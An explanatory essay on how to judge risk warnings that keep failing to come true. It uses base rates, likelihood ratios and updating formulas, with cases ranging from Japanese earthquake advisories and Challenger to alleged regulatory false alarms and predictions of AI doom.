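# How to judge risk warnings that keep not coming true

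## What an unfulfilled warning can mean

An unfulfilled warning is one whose stated time has passed, or which people have repeated for years, without anyone seeing the harm. Seismologists, doctors, auditors and critics of new technology have all given such warnings, and people now argue in much the same terms about repeated warnings over artificial intelligence. These warnings are hard to judge because a long period without the harm may mean that the warning was wrong, but it would usually follow a sound warning about a rare or slow harm too.

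The essay *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* describes a patient who wants to take 100 mg of an experimental drug. The doctor advises against it because nobody knows whether the drug is safe. The patient takes it anyway and is fine. The doctor advises against going any higher, but the patient takes 250 mg, then 500 mg, and is fine both times. Now convinced that the doctor is a fraud who has been wrong three times in a row, the patient takes 1,000 mg and dies.

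The story is invented, but early drug trials do carry this kind of risk. In 2016 a healthy volunteer in France died during the first human trial of a compound named BIA 10-2474. *Safety of healthy subjects in first-in-human multiple-dose studies* reports that the death came in the multiple-dose part of the trial. Most people regard the risk in such trials as acceptable. Researchers had already run a number of trials of other drugs with the same mechanism, according to a regulator's talk summarised in *The Association for Human Pharmacology in the Pharmaceutical Industry London Meeting 2018*. After the death, European regulators revised their guideline on first human trials.

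### Warnings and forecasts

A warning is a claim that something could happen, with advice to take care, unlike a forecast, which is a claim that it will happen by a certain date. The patient took the doctor's warnings for three failed forecasts, but the doctor had claimed only that nobody knew the drug to be safe at that dose.

When an earthquake of magnitude 7 or more strikes near the deep trenches off north-east Japan, the authorities advise coastal towns to be ready for a much larger one over the following week. They first did so in December 2025. In its notice on that advisory, *北海道・三陸沖後発地震注意情報について* (2025), the Japan Meteorological Agency based the advice on worldwide records from 1904 to 2017. Of 1,477 earthquakes of at least magnitude 7.0, 17 were followed within seven days and 500 km by one of at least magnitude 7.8, or about 1 in 100. If the agency had given the same advice after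 every one of them, 1,460 of the 1,477 warnings would have gone unfulfilled. The agency added that it was not announcing that a great earthquake would certainly come in any particular period.

No great earthquake came. The authorities issued a second advisory in April 2026. They put the chance of a mega-quake at 1%, compared with 0.1% in normal times, and again told the public that this was not a prediction (Yamaguchi, 2026, *Japan warns of slightly increased risk of mega-quake after a 7.7-magnitude one*). No great earthquake came that week either. A Cabinet Office official who announced the end of the advisory reminded residents that a major earthquake could still occur (Jiji Press, 2026, *Quake Advisory Lifted 1 Week after Major Temblor off Northeastern Japan*).

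A warning can be worth giving even if the disaster will not happen 99 times in 100. Checking an evacuation route takes a household a few minutes, while the earthquake of March 2011, one of the 17 cases, and its tsunami killed more than 22,000 people. A magnitude 7.3 shock had come two days before that magnitude 9.0 earthquake. An agency that waited until disaster was more likely than not would give no warning before nearly every rare disaster, so an agency that does its job well will seem wrong most of the time.

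This defence is open to abuse, because people who never give a probability or a date can never be proved wrong. *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* tries to show which warnings the defence covers. The danger the doctor warns about rises with each increase in dose, and some dose of any drug is toxic. By contrast, a woman predicts before every election that the party she fears will, if it wins, cancel elections and rule by dictatorship. That outcome does not grow more likely with each election until it becomes certain, so she cannot claim that she must eventually be right. The distinction is useful, but it leaves open the hardest question, which is when the danger will arrive. The toxic dose could be 1,000 mg or an amount that nobody would ever swallow, so the doctor still needs some reason to worry about the next dose in particular.

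### Five explanations and their traces

When nobody has seen the predicted harm, the argument for it may be flawed, the predicted timing may be wrong, or the harm may have been prevented, concealed or avoided by chance. The lack of visible harm fits all five explanations, but the other evidence an investigator should be able to find depends on which is true.

If a warning fails because its argument was flawed, a critic should be able to point to the bad step without relying on the outcome. On 16 October 2026, phones across much of Japan sounded an alarm for a magnitude 9.9 earthquake, which would have been the largest ever recorded. The real earthquake, off Russia's Kamchatka Peninsula, measured 6.9, and people in Japan barely felt it. *週刊地震情報 2026.10.18* (2026), from the forecasting company Weathernews, reports that the warning system was supposed to ignore stations more than 700 km from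 the source when it calculated magnitude, but this function was not working. The first fourteen estimates were around 6 to 7, and the fifteenth jumped to 9.9. If an argument is flawed, the smaller things it implied along the way should also have failed.

A warning can be right about the mechanism but wrong about the date. Jiji Press reported a 90% chance of an earthquake of around magnitude 8 off Nemuro, in Hokkaido, within 30 years; anyone who had said it would happen by 2025 would have been too early. If a warning was only early, the causes should still be building, as strain builds along a fault or as the patient's dose goes up, and the intermediate steps should be happening in the expected order, but late. If the supposed cause has stalled or reversed, "early" is a poor description of the warning.

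A warning may go unfulfilled because people took it seriously and did enough to prevent the harm, as many programmers say they did when they repaired computers' date code before the year 2000. This explanation requires a record showing that people acted in time and on a scale that matched the danger. It also implies that those who did little should have suffered more than those who did a lot. If both groups fared equally well, prevention is harder to believe.

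A warning may seem unfulfilled because the harm is already happening but is concealed, as it was while Bernard Madoff's clients received statements of profits that did not exist. The concealment need not be deliberate, since a disease may take decades to appear, or the damage may occur where few people look. If this explanation is right, there should be a specific reason why the usual checks miss the harm, and a better check should find it. Each thorough search that finds nothing counts against this explanation.

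A sound warning of an unlikely harm can go unfulfilled by chance, as with the two Japanese advisories. Examining a single case won't reveal this, because there is no faulty step, repair or hidden damage to find. The evidence comes from the whole set of similar warnings, where harm should follow at about the stated rate. Someone who put the risk at 1 in 100 and has seen no harm in 1,000 comparable cases can no longer attribute that to luck.

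Several of these can be true at once. *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner's chapter in a European Environment Agency volume on early warnings, gives the example of acid rain, which several critics of environmental regulation had listed among the scares that came to nothing. A US government research programme reported in 1996 that it had no evidence of damage to most forests. It did find damage in certain sensitive ones, especially high-altitude spruce and fir in the eastern states, and added that more forests might suffer unless the pollution fell. So the broadest version of the warning had not come true, but a narrower version had, in places that most people never visit. It is a separate question whether the other forests were never in danger or would have suffered later without cuts in pollution.

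Hansen and Tickner reviewed 88 cases that others had cited as needless regulation. They agreed in four cases: the American swine flu campaign of 1976, saccharin, food irradiation and a maize blight. They judged about a third of the cases to be real risks. In another third, the science was still unsettled, and critics had mistaken a lack of evidence of harm for evidence of safety.

More than 4 of the 88 alarms may have been false, because the analysis counted only those where a regulator had acted and later science gave at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the risk was absent. This excluded any alarm that regulators ignored, however baseless, and the analysis put the supposed link between coffee and pancreatic cancer in that group. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, also objected that an earlier publication of the analysis used questionable criteria and labelled highly uncertain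 risks as "real". Both points seem fair. They leave a more modest conclusion: people often declare a warning refuted while the evidence is still undecided, and its defenders can also declare it confirmed too early.

### Base rates, likelihood ratios and counterfactuals

Choosing among the explanations requires three ideas, which an invented example can illustrate. In the example, a county has 1,000 old bridges of the same design, and 10 of them collapse in one year. The base rate is how often an event of this kind happens, before anyone considers what is special about the case. Here it is 1 in 100 per year. The base rate depends on the reference class, which is the group of past cases one chooses to count. The Japanese advisories depend on this choice, because the base rate is about 1 in 1,000 for an ordinary week and about 1 in 100 for a week that follows a large earthquake.

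Suppose that inspectors had looked at all 1,000 bridges at the start of the year, and that the county then repaired none of them. The inspectors found cracks in 8 of the 10 bridges that later fell (80%) and in 99 of the 990 that stood (10%). A likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if one hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the rival hypothesis is true, so here it is 80% divided by 10%, or 8. Cracks are strong evidence, but only 8 of the 107 cracked bridges fell, or about 1 in 13. An inspector who warned about every cracked bridge would have given good advice, even though 99 of the 107 warnings would have been false alarms.

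A year without a collapse is also evidence, and we can weigh it with the same division. If cracks matter as much as the inspector thinks, a cracked bridge has a 99 in 107 chance of standing through the year, or about 92.5%. If cracks don't predict collapse, the chance is 99%. The ratio is about 0.93, which is so close to 1 that one such year should hardly change anyone's opinion of the inspector.

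Suppose the county repairs a cracked bridge and the bridge stands. Whether the repair saved it depends on what would have happened without the repair, which is called the counterfactual. Going by the earlier year, the bridge would very probably have stood anyway, and nobody can tell from one bridge. If the county repairs 107 cracked bridges and 1 falls, when about 8 would have fallen at the earlier year's rate, the evidence that repairs prevent collapses is much stronger, though it still assumes the two years were otherwise alike.

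### The claim, the person and the decision

The patient in the drug story decided after three harmless doses that the doctor was a fraud, and therefore that 1,000 mg was safe. Neither conclusion followed. Whether a claim is true, whether the person making it is reliable, and whether to act on it are separate questions, though an answer to one can help with another. A drug is no safer because a careless person called it dangerous, but the source of a warning does give some information about whether it is true. When Allan Mazur studied 31 health warnings from the 1950s and 1960s for features, visible from the start, that separated the true ones from the false, he considered who first raised the alarm and what biases the main sponsors held.

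Aesop's fable of the boy who cried wolf illustrates the same confusion. The boy tricks the villagers repeatedly, so they ignore his shouts when a wolf does come, and it eats the sheep. The villagers were right to distrust the boy. If he is as likely to shout when there is no wolf as when there is one, his shout has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should leave their estimate at the base rate for wolves in those hills. But it gives them no reason to think a wolf is *less* likely than on any other day. Whether they should climb the hill also depends on how long the walk is and what the flock is worth.

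The boy who cried wolf was lying, but people now use "crying wolf" for sincere alarms too, and even automatic ones. AsiaOne's *When Japan's earthquake warning system cries wolf* (2026) used the phrase for the magnitude 9.9 alert, which nobody had meant as a deception. A liar may lie again at any time, but engineers can find and correct a fault, as Japan's did within days according to Weathernews. After such a correction, the old failure is weaker evidence about the next alert.

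Many residents of Rikuzentakata, a coastal city that both earthquake advisories covered, seem to treat the questions separately. *認知度は58％まで向上 北海道・三陸沖後発地震注意情報 市がアンケート結果公表* (菅野, 2026) reports on a survey that the city sent to 1,000 adults in June 2026, after the second quiet week. Of those who replied, 90% still considered the advisories necessary, but 31% had done nothing in response to the latest one. Fewer than half replied, and those who did probably care more than average about earthquakes, so the true level of support may be lower. The head of the city's disaster office expected people to get used to quiet advisories, but he did not yet know whether they would make a habit of checking their supplies or of doing nothing.

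A fair judgement of an unfulfilled warning starts with its wording, because nobody can check a probability or a deadline that the speaker never gave. The order of work is then:

1. Establish what the person said, how likely they thought it, by what date, and how often they have said it.
2. Calculate how far the quiet since then should change one's mind.
3. Score the person on all their forecasts, including the ones that nobody remembers.
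4. Test each explanation against the traces it should have left.
5. Decide what to do in the meantime.

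## Establish what was predicted, by whom and how often

In *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, the political scientist John Mueller (2026) begins a list of failed prophecies with a British prime minister's declaration that the next war would wipe out European civilisation. Mueller links the fear to the chemical weapons of the First World War and points out that armies hardly used them in the Second. The speaker was Stanley Baldwin, by then a former prime minister, in a 1932 parliamentary debate on disarmament. Ben Landau-Taylor's Palladium essay, *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, quotes the passage at length. Baldwin was talking about aircraft, although some people then expected aircraft to drop gas. He also said that the young could prevent the destruction, which Mueller's shortened quotation omits.

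Whether a warning failed can depend on details like these, so it helps to record every warning on the same form. Here is the form, filled in for Baldwin.

| Entry | What to write down | Baldwin's warning |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker | Who gave the warning, and in what role | Stanley Baldwin, a former prime minister, speaking in Parliament in 1932 |
| Event | The harm, in terms that would let two strangers agree on whether it had happened | The end of European civilisation, chiefly through air power |
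| Probability | A number, or the words that stand in for one | No number; "as it will be" |
| Deadline | The date by which the harm should come | "When the next war comes", which he thought few of his colleagues would live to see |
| Conditions | What must happen first, or what would stop the harm | Young people might come to see military flying as evil and give it up |
| Source | The speaker's own words, with the sentences around them | The passage from the debate |
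| Outcome | What happened | War in 1939 and heavy bombing of cities; civilisation survived |

Every row has something in it, but nobody can score this warning because Baldwin never explained what "wiped out" meant or how confident he was. He was largely right if he meant that bombers would wreck Europe's great cities, but wrong if he meant the end of organised society, since Landau-Taylor estimates that the Second World War killed about 7% of Europe's people, and close to 40% in the worst-hit regions. "As it will be" sounds certain, but if he had been certain, he would have had little reason to appeal to the conscience of the young. Anyone who fills these gaps with a guess will judge Baldwin by that guess, so the honest entry is "not stated".

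The Japanese earthquake advisories leave no such gaps, because they specify the magnitude, area, period and probability.

The form also determines how to count repeated warnings. If a speaker repeats a warning for the same reasons, the new date goes under the old entry. If the speaker changes the deadline, the probability or the argument, the warning gets a new entry and the old one keeps its original deadline. Otherwise a person could push back the deadline every few years and never have a failed prediction on record.

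### How a record goes wrong

Warnings tend to become more definite as people retell them. An American editorial, Issues & Insights' *The Doomsday Cult Finds Its Latest Boogeyman* (2026), opens by quoting Jacob Coxon, a former employee of the AI company Anthropic, as saying that AI can kill us all by the end of the decade. In the post quoted later in the editorial, Coxon had attributed that belief to "the people building AI". The editorial also cites President Jimmy Carter's 1977 warning that the world could use up its proven oil reserves by the end of the next decade. In the speech, Carter said this could happen if oil consumption kept growing by 5% a year. Consumption did not keep growing that fast, so the outcome can't show whether his conditional warning was right.

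The warnings that are easiest to find are probably not typical. In *Apocalypse now?*, Rode and Fischbeck (2021) reviewed forecasts of climate catastrophe and found that those which mentioned uncertainty had a smaller presence online, and that scientists mentioned uncertainty far more often than other people did. A record compiled from web searches will therefore contain too many confident forecasts by non-scientists.

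Memory also biases the record, because a failed warning remains a good anecdote, while people soon come to see one that came true as just part of history. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, presents AI as the latest in a series of panics that all proved wrong. One of its examples is a pundit's 2019 warning about how many people the next pandemic would kill, but COVID-19 appeared at the end of that year and killed millions. Forecasters have the opposite bias about their own predictions. The engineer Dan Luu found in *futurist predictions* that poor predictors often pick out a few successes to sell their next predictions and never seriously examine their errors.

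Critics often blame a whole movement for what one member said. The biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted mass starvation in the 1970s. *The Limits to Growth* (1972), a study of resource depletion and pollution, stated its assumptions and cautioned that it was only a model, and it would be wrong to record Ehrlich's date against it. Landau-Taylor reasonably replies in Palladium that careful thinkers are usually happy to lend their authority to the popular versions. The form therefore includes an entry for any scientist who publicly endorses a dated prediction, but not for one who merely belongs to the same movement.

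Warnings that repeat one argument are not independent, however many people give them. In the 1932 debate, Frederick Seymour Cocks feared a new arms race and then a war in which civilisation would crack, and Clement Attlee feared that air warfare would wipe civilisation out. They and Baldwin made mostly the same argument, and one war tested all three warnings, so counting them as three failures would count the result of that war three times.

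The reverse mistake is to count a warning as failed when its condition never came about. People have argued that a nuclear war would end civilisation through blast, then through lasting fallout, then through soot that blocks the sun ("nuclear winter"). Critics can test parts of these mechanisms without a war. Landau-Taylor notes that smoke from Canadian wildfires in 2017 cleared from the upper atmosphere much faster than the models behind nuclear winter implied. But there has been no nuclear war, so civilisation's survival is not evidence against any of the three arguments. The absence of war does count against the political scientist Hans Morgenthau's 1979 claim that a nuclear war was on its way and that nothing could prevent it.

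### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

The claim that a ban was needless needs as much scrutiny as a warning, and Hansen and Tickner gave it more than most. The first volume of their series, published in 2001, covered only dangers that authorities had ignored. Its editors had invited industry to submit cases of needless precaution but received no suitable ones. For the second volume, Hansen and Tickner searched the literature for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They found their 88 cases this way, most of them in a handful of books.

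They counted a case as a "regulatory false positive" only if there had been regulatory action and, later, high confidence that there was no risk. Bans, restrictions and warning labels counted as action, but a decision to do more research did not. To judge the science, they went first to international bodies such as the World Health Organization, then to national agencies, and to individual journal articles only when neither had reviewed the question. They generally rejected the claim of a false alarm if expert panels disagreed, unless most scientists in the field accepted an explanation for the disagreement.

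Their published list divides as follows.

| Category | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Radon gas in houses |
| Science still undecided | 32 | Mobile phones and brain cancer |
| Alarm without regulation | 11 | The measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine and autism |
| Critics defined the risk too narrowly | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would raise another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
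| False positive | 4 | Saccharin |

Some of the supposed overreactions did not happen as critics described. The United States never banned nitrites, which can form carcinogens, because they also prevent botulism. In 1978 it required bacon producers to use less nitrite and to add vitamin C or a similar compound, which blocks the reaction that forms carcinogens. Critics had called the alarm over nitrites one of the greatest unfounded scares. They also blamed a halt in American nuclear construction on fear after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, but utilities had already deferred 122 of 191 planned or unfinished plants and cancelled nine by late 1975, largely for financial reasons.

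The four cases that Hansen and Tickner accepted have little in common:

- **Swine flu, 1976.** Twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill and one died, from a virus similar to that of the 1918 pandemic. President Ford set out to vaccinate the whole population. About 40 million people had the vaccine before officials suspended the programme over reports of a rare nerve disease, and the epidemic never came.
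- **Saccharin, 1977.** The sweetener caused bladder cancer in rats, so the United States required a warning label. Most scientists now agree that it does not have this effect in people.
- **Food irradiation.** American regulators withdrew approval for irradiated bacon in 1968 after animal studies suggested harm, and gave no new approvals for years. Later reviews found irradiated food safe to eat. Hansen and Tickner did not extend this verdict to the workers who operate the equipment.
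- **Southern corn leaf blight, 1971.** The US Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra maize because it expected the disease to return and destroy much of the crop. The disease did return, but did far less damage than the year before, probably because of the weather.

Hansen and Tickner thought several of these decisions were reasonable given the evidence at the time. In the flu case, though, an adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the danger was clearer, and the committee never properly discussed the idea. A British team had also infected six volunteers with the virus, and four developed only minor symptoms.

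Four in 88 is about 5%, but that figure depends heavily on the definition of a false alarm. Only 32 of the cases both drew a regulator's attention and had a settled answer to the original question. Of these, 28 were real risks and 4 were false positives, so 1 in 8 was false. If all 11 unregulated alarms were also false, the share would be 15 in 43, or about a third. That is an upper limit for this group, because the 11 include the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that injured many women. But the MMR scare surely belongs in any general count of false alarms. No regulator withdrew the vaccine, but frightened parents in Britain refused it and vaccination rates fell.

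Requiring high confidence of no harm also reduces the number of alarms classified as false. Hansen and Tickner themselves mention that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had put only one substance in its category for probable non-carcinogens. Because almost nothing can meet such a standard, many baseless alarms will remain among the 32 undecided cases, along with possibly some real dangers.

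Hansen and Tickner and the critics were also partly answering different questions. For 28 of the 88 cases, Hansen and Tickner cite *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times*, published by the American Council on Science and Health. By its own account, the book included very small risks that people had exaggerated, as well as risks that did not exist. Evidence that a hazard is real does not answer the complaint that people exaggerated it.

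The list counts some warnings more than once. Agent Orange, dioxin, the herbicide 2,4,5-T and the contaminated town of Times Beach are separate entries, but dioxin was the main worry in all four. The list classifies three as real risks and one as undecided.

*Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007), an earlier version of the analysis, concluded that concern about false positives is no reasonable argument against precaution. That conclusion is too broad for the evidence, because the 88 cases are critics' favourite examples rather than a sample of all warnings. They can show how well the critics' claims survive checking, but not how often warnings in general are false.

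### "People have always predicted catastrophe"

The same problem affects Mueller's list, which starts with Baldwin and H. G. Wells, continues through Morgenthau and fears about Japan, China and terrorism, and ends with AI. Mueller picked the earlier entries knowing that they had failed. He also quotes with approval a newspaper's view that society can restrain a dangerous innovation once it decides to. If so, restraint may explain some of the failed predictions on his list, and the forecasters may have been right about the danger.

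His sharpest remark is that Morgenthau's certainty undercut his credibility as time went by, whereas people who now give AI a 10% chance of wiping out humanity within a decade can survive the decade and say they were 90% right. One such forecast is hard to prove wrong, but a set of them can be tested, because about one in ten independent warnings at 10% should come true. Being as certain as Morgenthau was would not have been an improvement.

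Landau-Taylor makes a better argument, because he tries to explain why so many of these predictions spread. In his account, thinkers first describe something that would destroy civilisation if it went far enough, and their logic is usually sound. Some of them then argue, on much weaker grounds, that it could happen within a decade or two. Journalists, activists and novelists repeat the vivid version without the caveats. After twenty or thirty years, the public loses interest, often without anyone having refuted the original argument.

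If this is right, a frightening story can become popular whether or not the danger is real. Its popularity would then have a likelihood ratio near 1, so the fact that many educated people are worried would not be a good reason to worry more. In support, Landau-Taylor finds no popular fear during the Industrial Revolution that technology would end civilisation, and only a minor intellectual debate in the nineteenth century about coal running out. The fear became widespread after 1918, when the war had shaken people's faith in progress. That timing fits his theory, but weapons had also become much more destructive by then, so it fits a reasonable response to new evidence about as well.

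Allan Mazur's study of 31 American health warnings offers a more direct test. According to Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of his book, 18 of the warnings proved valid and 13 did not. Those that sources or journalists had hyped were as likely to be valid as the rest. So hype was no evidence that a warning was true, as Landau-Taylor's argument implies, but it was no reason to disbelieve the warning either. Landau-Taylor accepts the second point too, and says that each prediction should be judged on its technical merits.

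In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander objects to the cruder version of the argument. People once worried needlessly about coffee, but they worried too little about tobacco and leaded petrol. Anyone who uses past panics as a guide would have to show that needless panic is more common than neglected danger, and he doubts that anyone has. He admits that his own side makes the same mistake. Some people who worry about AI cite the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed the prospect of atomic power less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction, but one expert's error about physics is hardly evidence about AI.

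The blogger algon33 argues in *the doomers were right* that many of the warnings people laugh at came true. Machines put textile workers out of work, books weakened the habit of memorising long poems, and coffee houses helped revolutionaries to organise. Modern readers count these as false alarms because they like the results, but the people who gave the warnings would not have liked them. The "outcome" row should therefore record only whether the harm happened, not whether it was worth it.

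Readers who commented on the post objected that it cherry-picks as badly as the argument it attacks. For example, critics of Dungeons & Dragons said it would lead children to Satanism, and the post counts the popularity of devils and orcs as heroes as evidence for that warning, though Satanism remains a tiny religion. Readers also objected that some changes were part of trends already under way, so the thing people warned about may not have caused them. And a warning that manners or skills will decline is a poor guide to a warning that everyone will die. I think the objections succeed against the post's general claim, because the post often replaces the event people predicted, such as the ruin of society, with a milder one that did occur.

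### Which past cases to count

Both sides in this dispute are choosing a reference class. Prophecies that humanity or civilisation was about to end have a success rate of zero, which could hardly be otherwise, since such forecasts are "observed only in their failure", as Rode and Fischbeck put it. Prophecies of lesser catastrophes have done better. Cocks's 1932 speech would count as a failure among prophecies of the end of civilisation, but as a success among predictions of arms races and great wars.

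Mazur took his cases from a list of public controversies that another researcher had published in 1977, before it was clear whether many of the warnings were true, so hindsight had less chance to distort the selection. He found that 58% of the warnings were valid. Warnings from scientists doing ordinary research at established institutions were true more than twice as often as those from officials or citizen advocates. But these were health warnings about particular products and technologies, so they are weak evidence of how often experts are right about the end of the world.

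The choice of base rate can matter more than the new evidence. Suppose that new evidence favours a warning with a likelihood ratio of 8, the same strength as the cracks in the county's bridges. Someone who starts from a base rate of 1 in 100, a generous reading of the record of doomsday prophecies, would then give the warning about a 7% chance of being right, compared with about 92% for someone who starts from Mazur's 18 in 31.

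A third option is to count only warnings that give a mechanism others can check for how the harm would come about. This would exclude many vague warnings. It would still include some that failed, such as the warning about saccharin, where the mechanism was real in rats, and Szilard's warning in 1950 that "cobalt bombs" could make the whole earth lethally radioactive. Nobody built such bombs, and Landau-Taylor argues that the weather would have spread the fallout too unevenly to do that. The proportion of these warnings that came true is unknown. On a forum for effective altruists, a user named marcel2 reported asking several people in AI safety for a dataset of past predictions of doom from new technology and finding none. He suggested recording, among other things, whether several people who worked on the technology had thought it dangerous.

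Until someone builds that dataset, a sensible rule is to choose the reference class before looking up how its members turned out, then repeat the calculation with at least one other defensible class. The base rate is worth using if the two results are close. If they are as far apart as 7% and 92%, the judgement has to rest mainly on the warning's argument and evidence.

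## Calculate what the silence is worth

A base rate is only a starting point. Each occasion that then passes without harm is some evidence against the warning, and the higher the claimed risk, the stronger that evidence. One quiet year is strong evidence against a warning that gave a 90% chance of disaster within a year, but almost no evidence against one that gave a 2% chance.

### The updating formula

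Suppose a pessimist thinks that each occasion carries a probability p of harm, and an optimist thinks it carries a lower probability q. If the pessimist is right, an occasion passes quietly with probability 1 − p. If the optimist is right, it does so with probability 1 − q. One quiet occasion therefore has a likelihood ratio of (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is the same division as for the cracked bridge that stood for a year. When the occasions are independent, the ratios multiply, so after n quiet occasions:

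odds on the pessimist afterwards = odds before × ((1 − p)/(1 − q))^n

The odds here are the probability that the pessimist is right divided by the probability that the optimist is right, so even odds equal 1. The probability that the pessimist is right is therefore odds / (odds + 1).

Before the two Japanese earthquake advisories, someone might have been evenly split between the official view, that a large earthquake raises the week's risk to 1%, and the view that the risk stays at the ordinary 0.1%. Two quiet weeks multiply the odds of the official view by (0.99/0.999)², or about 0.98, which lowers this person's confidence in it from 50% to 49.5%.

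If the optimist thinks the risk is close to zero, the multiplier is (1 − p)^n. The table shows how a belief that starts at 50% changes.

| Risk claimed per occasion | Quiet occasions | Chance of that much quiet if the claim is right | Belief in the claim afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3 | 94% | 48.5% |
| 2% | 100 | 13% | 12% |
| 10% | 10 | 35% | 26% |
| 50% | 10 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 3 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

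The higher the risk a warning claims, the more each occasion without the event counts against it. Lowering your belief in a warning from 50% to below 5% takes 2 occasions without the event if the claimed risk was 90% each time, 5 if it was 50%, 28 if it was 10%, and 146 if it was 2%. If each occasion is a year, ruling out the 2% warning to that degree would take longer than a lifetime.

For small risks, a shortcut is to multiply n by p, which gives the number of harms the pessimist should have expected by now. If that number is 1 and none has happened, a belief of 50% should fall to about 27%. If it is 3, the belief should fall to about 5%.

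### Twenty-four safe flights

NASA's managers could point to 24 successful Shuttle flights, by the National Research Council's count, before they lost the Space Shuttle Challenger and its crew in January 1986. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official inquiry's report, the physicist Richard Feynman found that working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while management put it at 1 in 100,000. He pointed out that, at management's figure, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose one.

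Someone who initially thought the two figures equally likely should still have given the engineers' figure a 44% chance after 24 safe flights, because those flights favoured the managers' figure only slightly. The accident was much stronger evidence than all the safe flights combined. A loss was 1,000 times as likely at the engineers' figure as at the managers', so it would have raised the probability of the engineers' figure from 44% to 99.9%.

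Even the engineers may have been far too optimistic. A later NASA safety study, reported by collectSPACE, put the risk of catastrophe at 1 in 9 on each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 on each of the next 16, the last of which was Challenger's. At those rates, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row was only about 7%. Before the accident, a critic who claimed a risk of about 1 in 10 would have looked badly wrong. Anyone who had initially thought the critic and the engineers equally likely to be right should by then have given the critic only an 8% chance. That would have been the correct response to the flight record, even though the record was lucky.

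Feynman mainly objected to which flights people counted as successes. On several earlier flights, hot gas had eroded the O-rings, the rubber seals in the Shuttle's booster rockets. The seals were not designed to erode at all. But on one flight the erosion was only a third as deep as the cut that made a ring fail in a test, so officials spoke of a "safety factor of three". Feynman compared this to taking comfort from surviving the first shot in Russian roulette.

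The calculation should include near misses, each with its own likelihood ratio. Feynman argued that a system with a 1 in 100,000 chance of failure should have almost nothing but perfect flights, while a much riskier one should show visible trouble well before a disaster. A damaged seal is therefore evidence of the higher risk, but anyone who counts only disasters will record that flight as uneventful.

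### Steady and rising risks

The formula assumes that the risk is the same on every occasion, but risk can change over time. The hazard rate is the chance that an event happens in the next period, given that it has not happened yet. Radioactive decay is the standard example of a constant hazard rate. As *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) explains, an atom that has already lasted a long time has the same expected future as a new one. By contrast, an adult's chance of dying within a year rises with age.

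Scott Alexander relies on this difference in *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, the essay with the patient and the experimental drug. He argues that when a risk keeps rising towards an event that must eventually happen, the early warnings are bound not to come true and should not count as failed predictions.

He applies this to the war in Ukraine. Some commentators argued that people who feared escalation had been proved wrong, because Vladimir Putin had not started a world war when the West supplied HIMARS rocket launchers, ATACMS missiles or F-16 jets. Alexander replies that a reasonable version of the fear was that each new weapon carried about a 2% chance of a nuclear strike. After three new weapons and no strike, confidence in that view should fall from 50% to 48.5%, as in the top row of the table.

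Alexander also describes making the mistake himself. In 2024 he dismissed claims that President Biden's mind was failing, partly because Biden had seemed to refute similar claims in 2020 and 2022. But Alexander puts the chance that a man of Biden's age develops dementia at about 4% a year. If he had last considered the question two years earlier, there was about an 8% chance that the answer had changed since, regardless of the earlier false alarms.

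He advises starting with a schedule of risk, such as an actuarial table, and returning to it when someone's forecast fails. If a pundit announces that Fidel Castro is about to die and Castro lives, Castro's chance of dying next year is still the table's figure for a man his age.

The woman who predicts a dictatorship before every election is his example of a steady risk. Suppose a listener puts the risk at 0.00001% per term, she puts it at 90%, and the listener thinks the two figures are equally likely to be right. The listener's estimate is then 45%. After three terms without a dictatorship, the listener should think her figure has about a 0.1% chance of being right, and the estimated risk for the next term falls to 0.09%. If she had said 2%, she would have lost almost no credibility.

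In that example, neither person thinks the risk is falling, but the listener's estimate falls anyway because quiet terms make the higher figure less plausible. Something similar happens with hard drives. *Drive Failure and Lifetime Simulation in the Backblaze Drive Statistics Corpus, 2013-2026* (2026) explains that if several models each fail at a different but constant rate, the failure rate of the whole fleet will seem to drop with age. The weaker models fail first and leave the sturdier ones behind, though no individual drive has become more reliable.

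The philosopher Toby Ord shows in *The Lindy Effect* (2023) that this is quite general. When nobody knows the size of a hazard, long survival can suggest longer survival to come, even if the hazard is constant or rising. A rising hazard becomes more dangerous with time or dose, but each step without harm is also evidence that the danger was smaller than people feared.

### The drug, dose by dose

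Both effects appear in the drug story once we add numbers. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the drug has a lethal threshold between 0 and 1,000 mg, and that if it does, the threshold is equally likely to be at any dose in that range. If it doesn't, no dose up to 1,000 mg will kill.

It helps to imagine eight drugs that look identical. Four are harmless up to 1,000 mg. Of the other four, one becomes lethal below 250 mg, one between 250 and 500, one between 500 and 750, and one between 750 and 1,000. The patient has one of the eight, and nobody knows which. At the start, each 250 mg step has a 1 in 8 chance (12.5%) of containing the lethal threshold.

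If the patient survives 500 mg, the drug cannot be either of the two that kill below that dose. Two of the six remaining possibilities are lethal, so the chance that a threshold exists has fallen from 4 in 8 to 2 in 6. But one of those six kills in the next 250 mg, so the risk of the next step has risen from 1 in 8 to 1 in 6.

| Highest dose survived | Chance that a lethal threshold exists | Chance that the next 250 mg is lethal |
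|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 12.5% |
| 250 mg | 42.9% | 14.3% |
| 500 mg | 33.3% | 16.7% |
| 750 mg | 20% | 20% |

The patient and the doctor can therefore both be right. The doctor's theory is weaker than it was, as the patient says, because the chance that any threshold exists has fallen by a third. But the next step is also more dangerous than the earlier ones were, because any remaining danger must lie within a smaller range of doses. The patient's mistake was to treat the lower chance of a threshold as a measure of how dangerous the next step is.

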